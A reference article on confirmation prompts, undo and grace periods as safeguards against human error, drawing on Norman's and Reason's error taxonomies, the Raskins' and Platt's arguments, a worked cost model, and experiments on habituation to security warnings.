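# Confirmation Dialogs and Undo as Safeguards Against Mistaken Actions

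## Slips, mistakes and the moments when a system can catch them

A confirmation prompt is a question, usually some version of "Are you sure?", that a computer system displays before carrying out a request. Undo is a command that reverses an action after it has taken effect. Designers use both to keep a person's error from causing a loss, and they sometimes delay a request's effect for the same purpose. Which of these safeguards helps depends on the kind of error and how soon the person notices it.

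Suppose a photographer who is short of disk space wants to delete "Okafor wedding test", a folder full of trial exports. The folder listed just above it, "Okafor wedding", holds the only copies of 900 pictures. She clicks one line too high and presses Delete.

Four safeguards can help when a photographer mistakenly asks software to delete the folder "Okafor wedding": a prompt before the act, a delay before the effect, restoration afterwards and compensation afterwards. The software could ask her to confirm the deletion. It could also accept the request but wait an hour before erasing the folder, showing a Cancel button during this grace period. Or it could hide the folder at once but keep the data, so that she can restore everything the next day. If none of these safeguards exists and the pictures are gone, she can still compensate the couple, for example by returning the fee or photographing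 them again in their wedding clothes.

On a screen, it is easy to confuse cancelling a delayed action with reversing a completed one. A Mozilla bug report describes a page for browser add-on developers where clicking Delete produced the message "This file will be deleted on save. Undo". The file had not been deleted yet, so the "Undo" link only cancelled a pending request.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

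The photographer made a slip. The term comes from a general classification of human error that the psychologists Donald Norman, in the United States, and James Reason, in Britain, developed together. Norman (1983), in *Design Rules Based on Analyses of Human Error*, classed an error as a slip when the user's intention was proper but the result did not match it. In a mistake, the person carries out the plan as intended, but the plan itself is wrong.

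Suppose the photographer deletes "Okafor wedding" on purpose because she wrongly believes she copied it to her archive drive last week. This is a mistake rather than a slip, since she performs the action she intended. But the command and the missing pictures are the same as in the slip, so nothing on the disk distinguishes the two.

A lapse is a failure of memory. Here the photographer knows that no copy exists and plans to make one first, but the phone rings, and when she comes back she goes straight to deleting. In *The Design of Everyday Things*, Norman says that interruptions are the immediate cause of most lapses. He counts forgetting a step of the plan as a kind of slip, and forgetting the plan or the goal as a kind of mistake.

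Reason's 1990 definition, reproduced in the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, groups slips and lapses together as failures to carry out an action sequence or hold it in memory, whether or not the plan behind it was good. Norman's 1983 wording requires a proper intention, so only Reason's definition covers a slip made while carrying out a bad plan. For example, the photographer may wrongly trust her archive copy, set out to delete the wedding folder, and hit the trial exports by accident. A prompt that alerts her to the slip will then send her back to delete the wedding folder as she had planned.

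*The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of Reason's book *The Human Contribution*, gives medical examples of slips, lapses and mistakes. A physician who writes a prescription for 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who delivers a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who knows that an antibiotic must be adjusted for a patient with kidney trouble but uses the wrong formula has made a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who makes no adjustment because he doesn't know that kidney disease requires one has made a knowledge-based mistake. A confirmation dialog reading "Prescribe 5 milligrams?" might make the first physician look again, but the junior doctor would answer yes to a similar prompt because he believes his dose is correct.

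Slips and lapses are more common overall than mistakes because people spend most of their time on procedures they have already learned. MIT's *Lecture 7 Safety*, from a course on interface design, puts the typical chance of an error at 1 to 5 percent for each step of a learned procedure, and much higher for a step that involves applying rules or solving problems. The lecture gives no source for these figures and says they depend on context, so they are best taken as orders of magnitude.

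### Capture errors and description errors

In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, and proposed a mechanism behind slips, including two kinds that matter especially for deletion. A skilled person specifies an action only at the top level, for instance "drive home". Smaller learned routines, which he calls schemas, then handle the turning and braking, and each one starts when circumstances match its conditions well enough. This usually works well and leaves the mind free for conversation.

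A capture error can occur when two sequences of actions begin alike and the more frequent or better-learned one takes over from the intended one. Norman's example is a drive to the fish store that follows almost the same route as the drive home. If the driver doesn't remember the detour at the right junction, he arrives home without fish. An MIT lecture gives an example from the text editor vi, where ":w" saves a file and ":wq" saves it and quits. A user accustomed to typing the longer command may quit when she meant only to save. Similarly, a photographer who routinely copies pictures off a memory card and then wipes it might do so out of habit on the one day she means to keep the pictures on the card as a backup.

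In a description error, a person performs the right action on the wrong object because their mental description of the target is too vague to single it out. In Norman's collection, someone puts the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup with the same size of opening, and someone else throws a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket, which was in a different room. The photographer's original slip was also a description error, because "the Okafor folder" no longer identified a single folder once there were two. Norman adds that the error becomes more likely the more the right and wrong objects have in common and the more objects are present at once, as in most file listings.

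Experts make both slips and mistakes. They tend to slip more often than novices, because they act automatically while novices have to watch what they are doing.

### What each safeguard can catch

Norman argues that a person can detect a slip only if feedback lets her compare what she expected with what occurred, and the two do not match. The safeguards differ mainly in when they offer that comparison. The table applies this to the photographer.

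| What went wrong | Prompt before the act | Delay before the effect | Restoration afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture error: she meant to delete nothing | Can stop it if she reads the question | Can stop it if she notices in time | Works while the data survive |
| Description error: she meant the other folder | Can stop it if she reads the folder's name | Can stop it if she notices in time | Works while the data survive |
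| Lapse: she forgot to make a copy first | Helps only if the prompt mentions the missing copy | Can stop it if she remembers in time | Works while the data survive |
| Mistake: she believes in a copy that does not exist | Helps only if the prompt contradicts her belief | Helps only if the truth comes out in time | Works if the data outlast her belief |

Compensation has no column because it catches nothing. It starts from the loss, whatever sort of error led there.

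Whether a confirmation dialog catches an error depends largely on whether the user reads it. Norman describes two ways of closing the wrong window. In the first, he tries to type a capital W but presses Command instead of Shift, and Command-W is the shortcut for closing a window. The dialog box surprises him because he expected a letter, so he cancels. In the second, he decides to close a window of temporary notes without saving, but a different window is active. He expects the dialog box, so he confirms without reading it and loses the wrong text.

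Norman presents the second case as a mistake, then concedes that it is also a slip. Giving the command while the wrong window was active was the slip, and deciding not to read the dialog was the mistake. The more useful distinction may be whether the person expected a prompt. Any deletion prompt will alarm someone who never asked to delete anything, but someone who meant to delete a different folder expects the prompt and can notice the error only by reading the folder's name.

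So a prompt has to expose the error at the right level. Norman reports a driver who wanted his passenger to adjust the mirror but said "adjust the window", and repeated the request through several rounds of confusion without noticing. Norman attributes this to the driver monitoring whether he had pronounced the word properly, which he had. When asked "Delete this item?", the photographer may make the same kind of check and find nothing wrong, because she did want to delete an item.

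People can answer even a well-worded confirmation question without thinking. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) gives an example of a capture error in which a person clicks Close on a document after an hour of editing, gets a dialog box asking whether to close without saving, and automatically clicks Yes. Repetition encourages such errors because people respond less to a prompt as they get used to it, which psychologists call habituation.

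Mistakes are different because careful reading doesn't help much. The photographer who believes she has an archive copy can study the words "Delete Okafor wedding?" for a full minute and still agree with them. Norman says that close monitoring can even strengthen a person's confidence in a wrong plan, since every action matches it. To stop her, the prompt would have to supply a fact she lacks, for example that no other connected drive holds these files. Microsoft's design guidance points in this direction by listing unexpected or unintended consequences among the reasons to ask for confirmation. But software often can't determine which fact the user is missing.

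People usually discover a mistake only from its results, which may take a while to appear. Norman and his family once missed a turn on the way to a Californian ski area and drove for nearly two hours towards Las Vegas. They saw more and more billboards for casinos and explained them away as aggressive advertising. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Reason's remark that mistakes can pass unnoticed for long periods, and that even after detection people may debate whether they were mistakes. In another essay, Norman repeats a news item about a computer operator at Exxon who lost his job for destroying copies of thousands of documents, some of them potentially important to the Alaskan oil spill. The operator said that none of the tapes he erased was labelled "Do Not Destroy". Norman thinks the report has too little detail to support a conclusion. But if the operator's account is right, he erased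 the tapes he meant to erase, and a prompt naming each tape would not have prevented the loss.

A safeguard after the act has an advantage over a prompt here because it doesn't require the photographer to doubt herself when she is most sure. She only has to notice the loss while she can still reverse it. An hour's grace period is plenty if she sees the wedding folder vanish and the trial exports still there, but useless if she doesn't learn that the archive copy is missing until the couple orders a print in spring.

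Slips can go unnoticed too. One person in Norman's collection poured orange juice into a coffee cup, drank it, and noticed only when she wanted coffee and found the remains of the juice. People discover a slip quickly when they can see its result and it differs from what they wanted, so a deletion that leaves no trace on the screen is hard to notice.

### Restoration, compensation and irreversible actions

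Restoration means returning the affected state to exactly what it was before the action. For example, the photographer gets back all 900 files, in the same folder and with the same contents. Undo is the usual command for this, and a trash folder serves the same purpose.

Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. For example, a refund returns the customer's money, but the purchase and the refund both still happened. The photographer's second session with the couple is also compensation, though a rather poor form of it, because the guests have gone home and can't be in the new pictures.

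An action is irreversible if nobody can either undo its effects or acceptably compensate for them. The definition needs both conditions because some effects that can't be undone can still be compensated for. MIT's lecture points out that a person who prints a big file by mistake can't get the paper back. A new packet of paper makes up for that loss. But if a photographer loses a couple's wedding pictures, the couple must judge whether returning the fee is acceptable compensation, and they may well decide it isn't.

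Whether a command is irreversible therefore usually depends on the circumstances. A deleted folder, for example, can be restored if the drive has a good backup. In the lecture's other example, Outlook 2003 placed Remove near Save As in the menu for email attachments, and undo did not restore a removed attachment. The harm would depend on whether the sender still had the file.

An error can also destroy the means of undoing it. Norman describes an experimental text editor with separate modes for entering text and giving commands. A user who tried to insert the word "edit" while the editor was in command mode destroyed the entire manuscript and then the ability to undo the damage. A designer who relies on restoring lost work therefore has to ask whether the keystrokes that delete the work can also damage the stored copy.

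### When the person who approves is not the one who acts

In all these cases one person forms the intention, performs the act and answers the prompt. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), an email account or a database. When a person uses one, the agent performs the act, but the person still forms the intention and answers the prompt. If the photographer tells an agent to free some disk space, the agent selects the folders and writes the delete command. The software around it may then show her a permission prompt, which is a confirmation prompt for an action proposed by an AI agent. She can't compare the prompt with an action she just took herself, so she has to work out what the agent's command would delete and whether "free some disk space" covered it.

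## The argument that undo should replace "Are you sure?"

Some interface designers considered confirmation prompts nearly worthless long before people used them to approve the actions of AI agents. Jef Raskin, who created the Macintosh project at Apple, made this argument in his book *The Humane Interface* (2000). David Platt's 2005 column for programmers, *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, called confirmation evil and urged abolishing it everywhere. In 2007, Raskin's son Aza summed up the argument in the title of his List Apart article, *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*.

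The argument is that people stop reading a prompt they see often, and that they notice a mistake just after acting, when the prompt has gone. Undo, unlike a prompt, also requires no extra step on the many occasions when they have made no mistake.

### How the prompt becomes part of the gesture

Jef Raskin used the word "gesture" for an action that a person finishes without conscious thought once she has started it. *Usability issues for a humane interface*, his one-page summary of his rules, gives the example of typing, where the letter "t" is a gesture for a beginner and the whole word "the" is one for a more experienced typist. Deletion can also become a gesture. At first, a person presses Delete and then decides whether to click OK. After enough repetitions, the two acts become one, which Aza Raskin says our hands have memorized "as a single continuous gesture".

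Neither Raskin blames the user for this. Jef Raskin's first rule is that an interface *should* be habituating, because habit frees a person's attention for the work. Brown University's *Jef Raskin The Humane Interface*, course notes on his book, compares attention to a spotlight that illuminates one thing at a time. Raskin called that thing the "locus of attention". When a photographer is clearing out old folders, her attention is on the folders, and she has already decided to delete them by the time the prompt appears.

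According to the Brown notes, Raskin objected to varying the prompt to prevent a habit, because a task that keeps changing distracts people from their work and annoys them. A correction to the book, published by InformIT (2000), adds that even an unpredictable confirming action cannot prevent a habit of confirming unless it draws attention back to the decision itself. If the photographer has to solve a puzzle before deleting, she will think about the puzzle instead of the deletion. Aza Raskin raises the same objection to making people type a name to confirm. He also expects flashing screens and loud noises to make people click OK faster, though he has no data for this, and the experiments on habituation came from other researchers.

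In Salon's *Undo me!* (2000), a columnist describes losing an hour of board-meeting minutes on a Palm Pilot, a pocket computer. When another board member asked for a copy, the columnist meant to choose "Beam Memo" from a menu but hit "Delete Memo", read the confirmation box as "Beam current memo?" and clicked OK. The columnist blames habit, but was also expecting a question about beaming, which explains the misreading at least as well.

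Confirmation prompts do stop some errors. When Norman pressed Command-W by accident, the confirmation box startled him into clicking No. Platt says he has never done this or seen anyone do it, and asks whether his readers ever have. His suggestion that it never happens is too strong, but the argument against prompts holds as long as their catch rate, the share of errors they stop, is low.

### Errors that people notice just after the act

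Aza Raskin opens his article with the sinking feeling of realizing, "just a split second too late", that one shouldn't have clicked OK. If people tend to notice a mistake right after clicking, a safeguard should be available at that moment. One reader commented that people who wrongly destroy their work almost always realize it within a second or two. That sounds right for many slips, but neither the reader nor Raskin offers a measurement.

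Good undo designs also make errors easier to notice. Guido van Rossum (2005), in *Are Confirmation Dialogs Harmful?*, praised how Gmail handled an abandoned reply. The Discard button was next to the Save button, so slips were likely. Clicking Discard replaced the editor with a notice that the message was gone and a link to undo this, so a user who had meant to click Save could see the mistake at once.

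According to Aza Raskin, Google Calendar had a warning but no undo. He sometimes deleted the wrong event and then couldn't tell which one he had lost. Undo would have restored the event and shown him what it was.

### What the prompt costs when nothing is wrong

A confirmation prompt takes time from everyone who deletes the right thing. Each deletion takes two button presses instead of one, according to MIT's lecture. Platt points out that a car starts without a confirmation step when the driver turns the key, and that a supermarket clerk doesn't ask whether a customer really wants her groceries. Both acts are easy to reverse, since the driver can turn the key back and the customer can return the goods. He concludes that repairing the few errors is more efficient than interrupting every user every time.

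That claim is about quantities, so this reference uses its own model to examine it, with illustrative values rather than measured ones. Let *p* be the probability that an action is an error, and *L* the loss if the error stands. A prompt takes time *c* to answer and catches a fraction *d* of errors. With undo, the person notices an error in time with probability *u*, and reversing it takes time *r*.

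With a prompt, every action costs *c*, and the errors that get past the prompt cost *L* each. The average cost per action is

c + p(1 − d)L.

With undo, a correct action costs nothing. An error costs *r* if the person notices it in time and *L* if she doesn't, so the average cost per action is

p[ur + (1 − u)L].

Suppose one deletion in a hundred is an error, the low end of the MIT lecture's range for slips, and each uncorrected error destroys an hour's work (3,600 seconds). Suppose also that the prompt takes 2 seconds and catches one error in five, while people notice nine errors in ten soon enough to undo them, which takes 5 seconds. With the prompt, the average time lost per deletion is 2 + 0.01 × 0.8 × 3,600, or 30.8 seconds. With undo, it is 0.01 × (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3,600), or about 3.6 seconds.

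| Average cost per deletion | People notice nine errors in ten (u = 0.9) | People notice no error in time (u = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 36.0 s | 36.0 s |
| Prompt alone | 30.8 s | 30.8 s |
| Undo alone | 3.6 s | 36.0 s |
| Prompt and undo together | 4.9 s | 30.8 s |

When nobody notices an error in time, undo doesn't help and the prompt is better. With these values, though, undo is better once people notice about 15 percent of their errors in time, so users don't have to be especially observant.

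A prompt is better than no safeguard only when pdL, the average loss it prevents per action, exceeds *c*, the time it takes. Here pdL is 7.2 seconds, so the 2-second prompt is worth using. It would not be if the catch rate fell below 6 percent, or if the loss from an error were under 1,000 seconds, about 17 minutes. Many everyday prompts guard against losses smaller than that.

Platt argues that the worst confirmations are those for actions the user can undo anyway, such as moving a file to the Recycle Bin. On the table's values he is right, since adding a prompt when undo is already available takes 2 seconds per deletion and saves about 0.7 (bottom row). The saving assumes that people are as likely to notice errors that slip past the prompt as any others. If each error destroyed three hours' work instead of one, the prompt would be worth having even alongside undo.

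### The missing experiments

Jef Raskin wrote that only testing can determine whether an interface suits its users. Yet experiments that compare undo directly with confirmation are hard to find, and neither Aza Raskin nor Platt cites one. So the model's values for *d* and *u* can't both come from a single study.

UXmatters' *Are You Sure Versus Undo Design and Technology* (2020) describes how one designer moved from message boxes to "inline guards" and then to undo, which comes fairly close to a comparison. With an inline guard, tapping Remove on a list item turns that row into the confirmation prompt, so the user can see which item it concerns. After usability tests, he made the change in the row more prominent. He also moved the buttons so that an accidental second tap would not confirm the deletion, and made the row ignore second taps for a tenth of a second.

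Some users still deleted items by accident. Others tapped Remove, didn't see that they had to confirm, and moved on, leaving the item in the list. The cost model doesn't include this second failure, in which a prompt blocks an action the user wanted. The designer gives no error counts, and he came to prefer undo, so his account is suggestive at best.

### The cost of building undo

A confirmation prompt is much easier to program than undo. InformIT's *Bad UI of the Week* notes that a dialog box usually takes a single line of code, whereas undo across a whole program can need a lot of data structures and housekeeping. The Salon columnist, who was also a programmer, explains that the program must remember every change to the user's data. It is easy to miss some. In Microsoft Word at the time, undo restored the document but not the clipboard, so a user who copied a paragraph, cut its last sentence,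 undid the cut and then pasted would get only the sentence.

Platt concedes that undo takes "an enormous amount of effort". Aza Raskin says the programmer's convenience is no excuse, which is a fair criticism but doesn't reduce the work.

A better reply is that a limited form of undo can take little work to build. The UXmatters designer says that developers often hate the idea of undo at first and expect it to take a great deal of work. His own version only marks a row for deletion and deletes it when the user leaves the page. If the phone loses its connection, the mark disappears and the item survives. Strictly, this is a grace period with a button labelled "Undo". Several of Aza Raskin's readers recommended soft delete, where the database flags a record as deleted and hides it but keeps the data. Neither method requires the program to record every change. Both suit deleting single items,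 but they don't settle what should happen when several people edit the same data.

The time spent building undo is also spread over many uses. Suppose undo takes a programmer 160 hours longer to build than a prompt, and an hour of her time counts the same as an hour of a user's. With the values above, undo saves about 27 seconds per deletion compared with the prompt, so it makes up for the extra building time after roughly 21,000 deletions. A thousand people who each delete one thing a day will reach that number in three weeks. But if an error loses only a minute's work, the sensible alternative to undo is no safeguard at all, and the same thousand people would need more than three years to make up for the time spent building it.

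Confirmation prompts may have lasted because undo saves users time but the software company has to pay a programmer to build it. One of Aza Raskin's readers suspected that undo is hard, expensive and "doesn't sell well on boxes".

### Errors that nobody notices in time

Undo can't help someone who doesn't know that anything is wrong. The Salon column describes a man who used Quicken, a program for household accounts, and accidentally changed the year of a credit card charge from 1999 to 1909. He spent several hours trying to work out why a transaction had vanished while his register still balanced. The columnist thinks that an undo for the last transaction would have saved him the trouble, but it would have worked only if he had noticed that the charge was missing before he changed anything else.

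The prompt "Change the year to 1909?" might well have stopped him, because he never meant to touch the year. But the program couldn't have distinguished accidental edits from deliberate ones, so it would have had to prompt him for every edit, and he would soon have stopped reading the prompts. A check that prompted only for implausible dates would avoid this, but it would miss a slip from 1999 to 1998.

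The more practical remedy is to keep actions reversible for longer, which raises *u*. Gmail, for example, kept deleted messages in a trash folder after the undo link had gone. Some of Aza Raskin's readers objected that this can conflict with privacy, since people sometimes delete things to get rid of them for good. Another reader replied that the program could tell users how long they can undo a deletion, such as ten minutes.

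Habit can make undo ineffective, just as it can with prompts. According to AskTog, a site on interaction design, the Macintosh trash can icon for years bulged as soon as it held a single document, so users got into the habit of emptying it straight away. This made deletion a two-step operation and removed the undo that the trash can was meant to provide. Raskin's point about gestures therefore applies to any system where users can end the reversible period themselves. Platt suggests that the Recycle Bin should delete files automatically after a set time, so that people seldom need to empty it.

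### Whether easy reversal makes people plan less

People who can undo anything may stop thinking ahead. O'Hara and Payne (1999), in *Planning and the user interface*, tested the more general idea that people plan more when each action takes more time or effort. Their first experiment used the slide-jump puzzle, in which pieces slide into an empty space or jump over a neighbour. They made only the undo command harder to use. Participants with the harder undo planned more and solved the puzzle in fewer moves.

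The second experiment used the 8-puzzle, in which people slide numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid until they reach a given arrangement. The computer blocked input for a few seconds after every move. The third experiment used this kind of lockout in a task resembling office administration. The results were similar, with more planning and shorter solutions.

In 1998 the same two psychologists had varied the effort of making any move. *Interfaces to Encourage Look-ahead* (Stephen Chambers, 2006), a thesis that Payne supervised, reports that 8-puzzle players whose interface demanded more effort needed fewer moves and, by the end of testing, less time. They kept this advantage after switching to an interface where moves were easy. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, everyone used a keyboard, and those whose moves took more effort again needed fewer moves.

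There is decent evidence that easy reversal reduces planning, at least in puzzles, but it is much less clear that more friction is always better. Chambers made 8-puzzle players enter at least three moves at a time, which did not improve their performance and may have harmed it. When he gave players a scoreboard that rewarded looking further ahead, their solutions became more efficient and took no longer overall. In an older experiment with 20 subjects, *A Study of User Behavior in Problemsolving with an Interactive Computer* (Seven, Boehm and Watson, 1971) locked some users out between attempts at a planning problem. Those who had to wait five minutes did better work in less time than those with free access, but an eight-minute wait was disruptive.

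A prompt also slows every action, so it might encourage planning as O'Hara and Payne's lockout did, although their participants couldn't dismiss the lockout with a click.

Two virtual reality experiments studied how undo affects people's behaviour. *UndoPort* (2023) let participants who moved by teleporting reverse their last jump. Their error rates rose, seemingly in part because undoing was easy. But undoing was also a fast way to travel, and they took no longer to find what they were looking for. In *Just Undo It* (2024), people sharing a virtual space used undo whenever it was available. They felt more successful, though they weren't necessarily so, and some said they were willing to take risks.

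Whether this counts against undo depends on how much harm the extra errors do. Platt thinks people learn a program mainly by trial and error, and he values undo because it lets them try commands without fear. *Undoing in human planning* offers some support for this view. Its subjects connected as many dots as they could on a map with a limited length of line. In some trials they could take back any step, and undoing helped them. O'Hara and Payne judged their participants partly by the number of moves, and by that standard an attempt that someone takes back is a waste, even if it leads to a better result.

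If undo made people careless, their *p* in the cost model would be higher. With the values above, it would have to rise from 1 percent to about 8.4 percent before undo lost its advantage over the prompt. None of these experiments measured the error rate in ordinary deletion, but an eightfold increase would be surprising. The greater danger is that people used to undo will act just as freely where they don't have it. O'Hara and Payne's 1998 result shows that careful habits can survive a change to an easier interface, but it doesn't settle whether careless habits would persist in a less forgiving one.

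### Rare acts that undo cannot reverse

The MIT lecture generally favors undo but says that significant irreversible actions may need a confirmation prompt. For these actions, shown in the right-hand column of the table, people lose 30.8 seconds per action with a prompt and 36 with undo. The advantage is small because the prompt catches only one error in five. If the prompt were rare enough for people to read it, and caught half their errors, the loss would fall to 20 seconds.

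Platt rejects even this exception. He says that a system with proper undo has only one destructive operation, emptying the Recycle Bin, and that the prompt there makes up for a badly designed menu. "Explore" was next to "Empty Recycle Bin", so a user who slid three places down the menu instead of two would choose the wrong command. He would have users empty the bin with an action that no other command used, such as clicking while holding down a key.

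This is good advice for slips, and it works by lowering *p* instead of raising *d*. If the special action halved the error rate, the average time lost would fall from 36 seconds to 18 without a prompt. But it does little to prevent mistakes, because the photographer who wrongly trusts her archive copy will still hold down the key and click. Platt's single destructive operation is also plausible for files on one computer, but not for a program that sends email or makes payments.

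Designers who keep a confirmation prompt for actions that can't be undone have a reason to remove prompts from actions that undo covers. By the Raskins' and Platt's reasoning, each unnecessary "Are you sure?" trains people to click through the necessary ones.

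## Why people stop reading confirmations and warnings

The Raskins and Platt attribute unread prompts to habit. Research on security warnings, which interrupt people similarly, suggests that at least three processes can lead to the same careless click. People may pay less attention to a warning after seeing it repeatedly, click so often that they do it automatically, or reasonably conclude that the warning is nearly always wrong. The difference matters to designers because changing a warning's appearance may regain people's attention but won't persuade those who think it is false.

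### Habituation, practised responses and reasoned disregard

Habituation, or responding less to something as it becomes familiar, is one of the simplest forms of learning, and biologists have found it even in single-celled organisms. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) stress that habituation happens without awareness and doesn't depend on what the person does next. A photographer who has seen the same deletion prompt fifty times will look at it less, whichever button she presses.

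A practised response, by contrast, is automatic, much like the actions Jef Raskin calls gestures. The photographer may see the box clearly and still press OK before she has considered it.

Reasoned disregard means ignoring a warning because similar warnings have been unreliable. If the last fifty warnings of some kind were false alarms, and checking each one takes a minute, it may be reasonable to ignore the next. Someone who ignores a warning for this reason may still have read it.

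All three processes lower a prompt's catch rate, so counting clicks can't distinguish them. The table lists some observations that might. These predictions are idealized, and most people probably show a mixture of all three processes.

| Observation | Habituation | Practised response | Reasoned disregard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning looks new but is no more accurate | Attention returns for a while | Little change if the button stays in place | Little change |
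| The person sees no warnings for a day | Attention partly recovers | Little change | Little change |
| The buttons swap places | Little change beyond the novelty | Wrong clicks or hesitation | Little change |
| The warnings become accurate but look the same | Little change at first | Little change at first | People heed them once they learn of it |
| Someone asks her what the warning said | She often can't answer | She often can't answer | She can usually answer |

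### Brain responses to repeated warnings

The most direct evidence for habituation comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses changes in blood oxygen to track brain activity. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues reported in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015) that activity in visual processing areas fell sharply the second time people saw a warning, and kept falling after that. According to Ars Technica's *MRIs show our brains shutting down when we see security prompts* (2015), the experiment had 25 participants, who each viewed 560 images.

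The researchers also tested "polymorphic" warnings, whose colors, text and shapes change each time they appear. The response to these fell less. In a second experiment, the researchers tracked participants' mouse movements on a laptop as a sign of attention. By this measure, attention to the polymorphic warnings again fell less.

A drop at the second viewing is hard to explain as a reasoned decision to disregard the warning, since seeing a warning once gives people almost no evidence about whether it is reliable. They have also had little practice with it by then. But a weaker response in the brain's visual areas doesn't prove that someone would ignore the warning. The response may be weaker partly because a familiar picture takes less effort to recognize.

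Alarming content doesn't seem to prevent the decline in response to repeated warnings. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (2020), Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues showed 22 people 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary screenshots of programs such as Word and Excel, six times each. Some brain regions responded more strongly to the warnings, but their responses to both kinds of image weakened at a similar rate. General tiredness can't explain the decline, because another 20 screenshots, each shown only once, produced a stronger response in nearly every region than the last showing of the repeated images.

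An earlier paper from the same group, Anderson, Vance and colleagues' *Users Aren't (Necessarily) Lazy* (2014), reported that habituation was more severe for security warnings than for ordinary software. Both papers found that people habituate to warnings, but their results are otherwise hard to reconcile, and because the teams overlap, neither is an independent replication of the other.

Each of these experiments took place in a single session, so they did not test whether a night's rest undoes the effect. To find out, Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people at the same time of day for five consecutive days. Every day the participants saw 20 warnings four times each in the same form and another 20 in four different forms, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Each image appeared for three seconds while they rated its severity. An eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the eye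 rests on one spot.

The average number of eye fixations fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered slightly overnight, with the first viewing of a warning on a new day drawing about 0.37 more fixations than the last viewing the day before. In the brain scans, recovery was significant on the second, third and fourth days but not on the fifth. Attention to varied warnings fell more slowly but recovered no better overnight.

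The overnight recovery points to habituation more specifically than the other results do, because a considered opinion of a warning should not fade by morning. But the effect was rather small, and it came from 15 young adults lying in a scanner with nothing at stake.

### Three weeks of risky apps

To find out whether people also act differently, Vance and colleagues ran a field experiment in which students used their own Android phones. Each weekday for three weeks, participants visited an app store the researchers had secretly built. They had to install three of the day's ten apps and rank them. Before each installation, a box listed the permissions the app requested.

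Participants were instructed not to install any app that asked for one of four permissions: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting her photos, recording from the microphone at any time, and selling her browsing data. They had to pass a quiz on this list before they started, and were warned that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many apps that asked for these permissions.

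Of the 134 students who began, 102 took part for at least seven days. One group of 55 always saw the same style of box, while the other 47 saw a style that kept changing. At first, both groups refused 87 percent of the risky apps. By the end, the group with the unchanging style refused 55 percent, while the group with the changing style refused 76 percent.

This decline occurred even though participants saw fewer than five permission boxes a day. In the statistical model, each box lowered the odds of refusing the next risky app by about 2.7 percent in the unchanging group and 1.2 percent in the varied group. Over the roughly 71 boxes that a participant saw in three weeks, a 2.7 percent reduction each time cuts the odds to about a seventh of their starting value.

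The gap between the groups is decent evidence that students didn't ignore the warnings only because they had judged them empty. Changing a box's color or making it swing into view doesn't make the app behind it any more dangerous, so it gave students who had made that judgment no reason to refuse more often. In a final survey, participants still rated their concern about the four risky permissions at 6.03 out of 7, compared with 1.97 for the harmless ones. But people can easily claim concern in a survey, especially when researchers have told them what to worry about.

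Part of the decline may still reflect reasoned judgment. The researchers had checked that the apps were safe, so students who ignored a warning suffered no harm and had some grounds to doubt the next one. Refusals fell by 11 points even among students who saw the varied boxes. All of those students noticed that the boxes changed, and some may have guessed that this was the point of the experiment.

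The field evidence for recovery is weaker. After a break of a day or more, the odds of refusing a risky app were about 2.2 times as high. This result was significant on the one-sided test the researchers used, but would narrowly miss significance on the more usual two-sided test.

These figures also help with the comparison between prompts and undo, which used a catch rate of one error in five only as an illustration. If a prompt caught 87 percent of errors, the average loss per deletion would fall to 6.7 seconds, and at 55 percent it would be 18.2 seconds. Undo would still do better, at 3.6 seconds, if people notice nine errors in ten. Where undo is impossible, a drop from 87 to 55 percent through habituation would nearly triple the loss. The catch rate is probably lower outside an experiment, since computer users aren't tested on which deletions they will regret.

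### Learning from other dialogs

People also respond to new prompts in ways they learned from older ones. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, in a 2 × 2 × 3 design. Polite wording lowered the rate of consent, although social psychology would predict the opposite. Button labels suggesting that the decision was voluntary also lowered it.

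The researchers thought that the more a dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it without thinking, because years of licence agreements had taught them to click "accept" to continue. To distinguish careful from careless answers, the researchers looked at how long people took to respond and whether they opened the online help. They thought that politeness had a small positive effect, but that the careless answers outweighed it.

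This looks like a habitual response to a familiar cue. But part of the effect could arise because wording a button as a choice makes it clear that people can refuse. Few people gain anything from reading a licence agreement, so accepting whatever resembles one can also be a reasonable shortcut.

Vance and colleagues review several earlier experiments on the same question. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) showed people the same dialog many times in quick succession and then changed its text, and only 14 percent noticed the change at once. Sunshine and colleagues (2009) found that participants remembered how they had answered an earlier warning and gave the same answer to a new one, even if the risk had changed. Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón (2007) randomized the positions of the option buttons, and people ignored the message less often in risky situations. They attributed this to reduced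 habituation, but moving the buttons interferes with a practised click at least as directly as it reduces habituation.

Habituation to ordinary notifications can carry over to serious warnings. *The Fog of Warnings* reports this effect for security warnings in two field experiments and an fMRI experiment. It can happen even when people know the difference between the two. The effect was weaker when the warnings looked different from notifications or required a different kind of interaction.

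That is good evidence that unnecessary prompts weaken the necessary ones. It also makes the problem harder to solve, because a developer who writes a careful prompt can't control the careless ones in other software.

### When ignoring a warning makes sense

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, thought that security experts were blaming users for sensibly ignoring advice. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), he argued that following security advice often takes more effort than it could save. For example, if an attack hits 1 percent of users a year and each victim spends ten hours cleaning up, advice that prevented every case would have to take each user less than a second a day to be worthwhile.

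In general, if advice lowers a person's yearly chance of harm by Δp and the harm is H, it is worth following only when the burden of following it is less than Δp × H. The earlier condition for a worthwhile confirmation prompt, *c* < *pdL*, has the same form.

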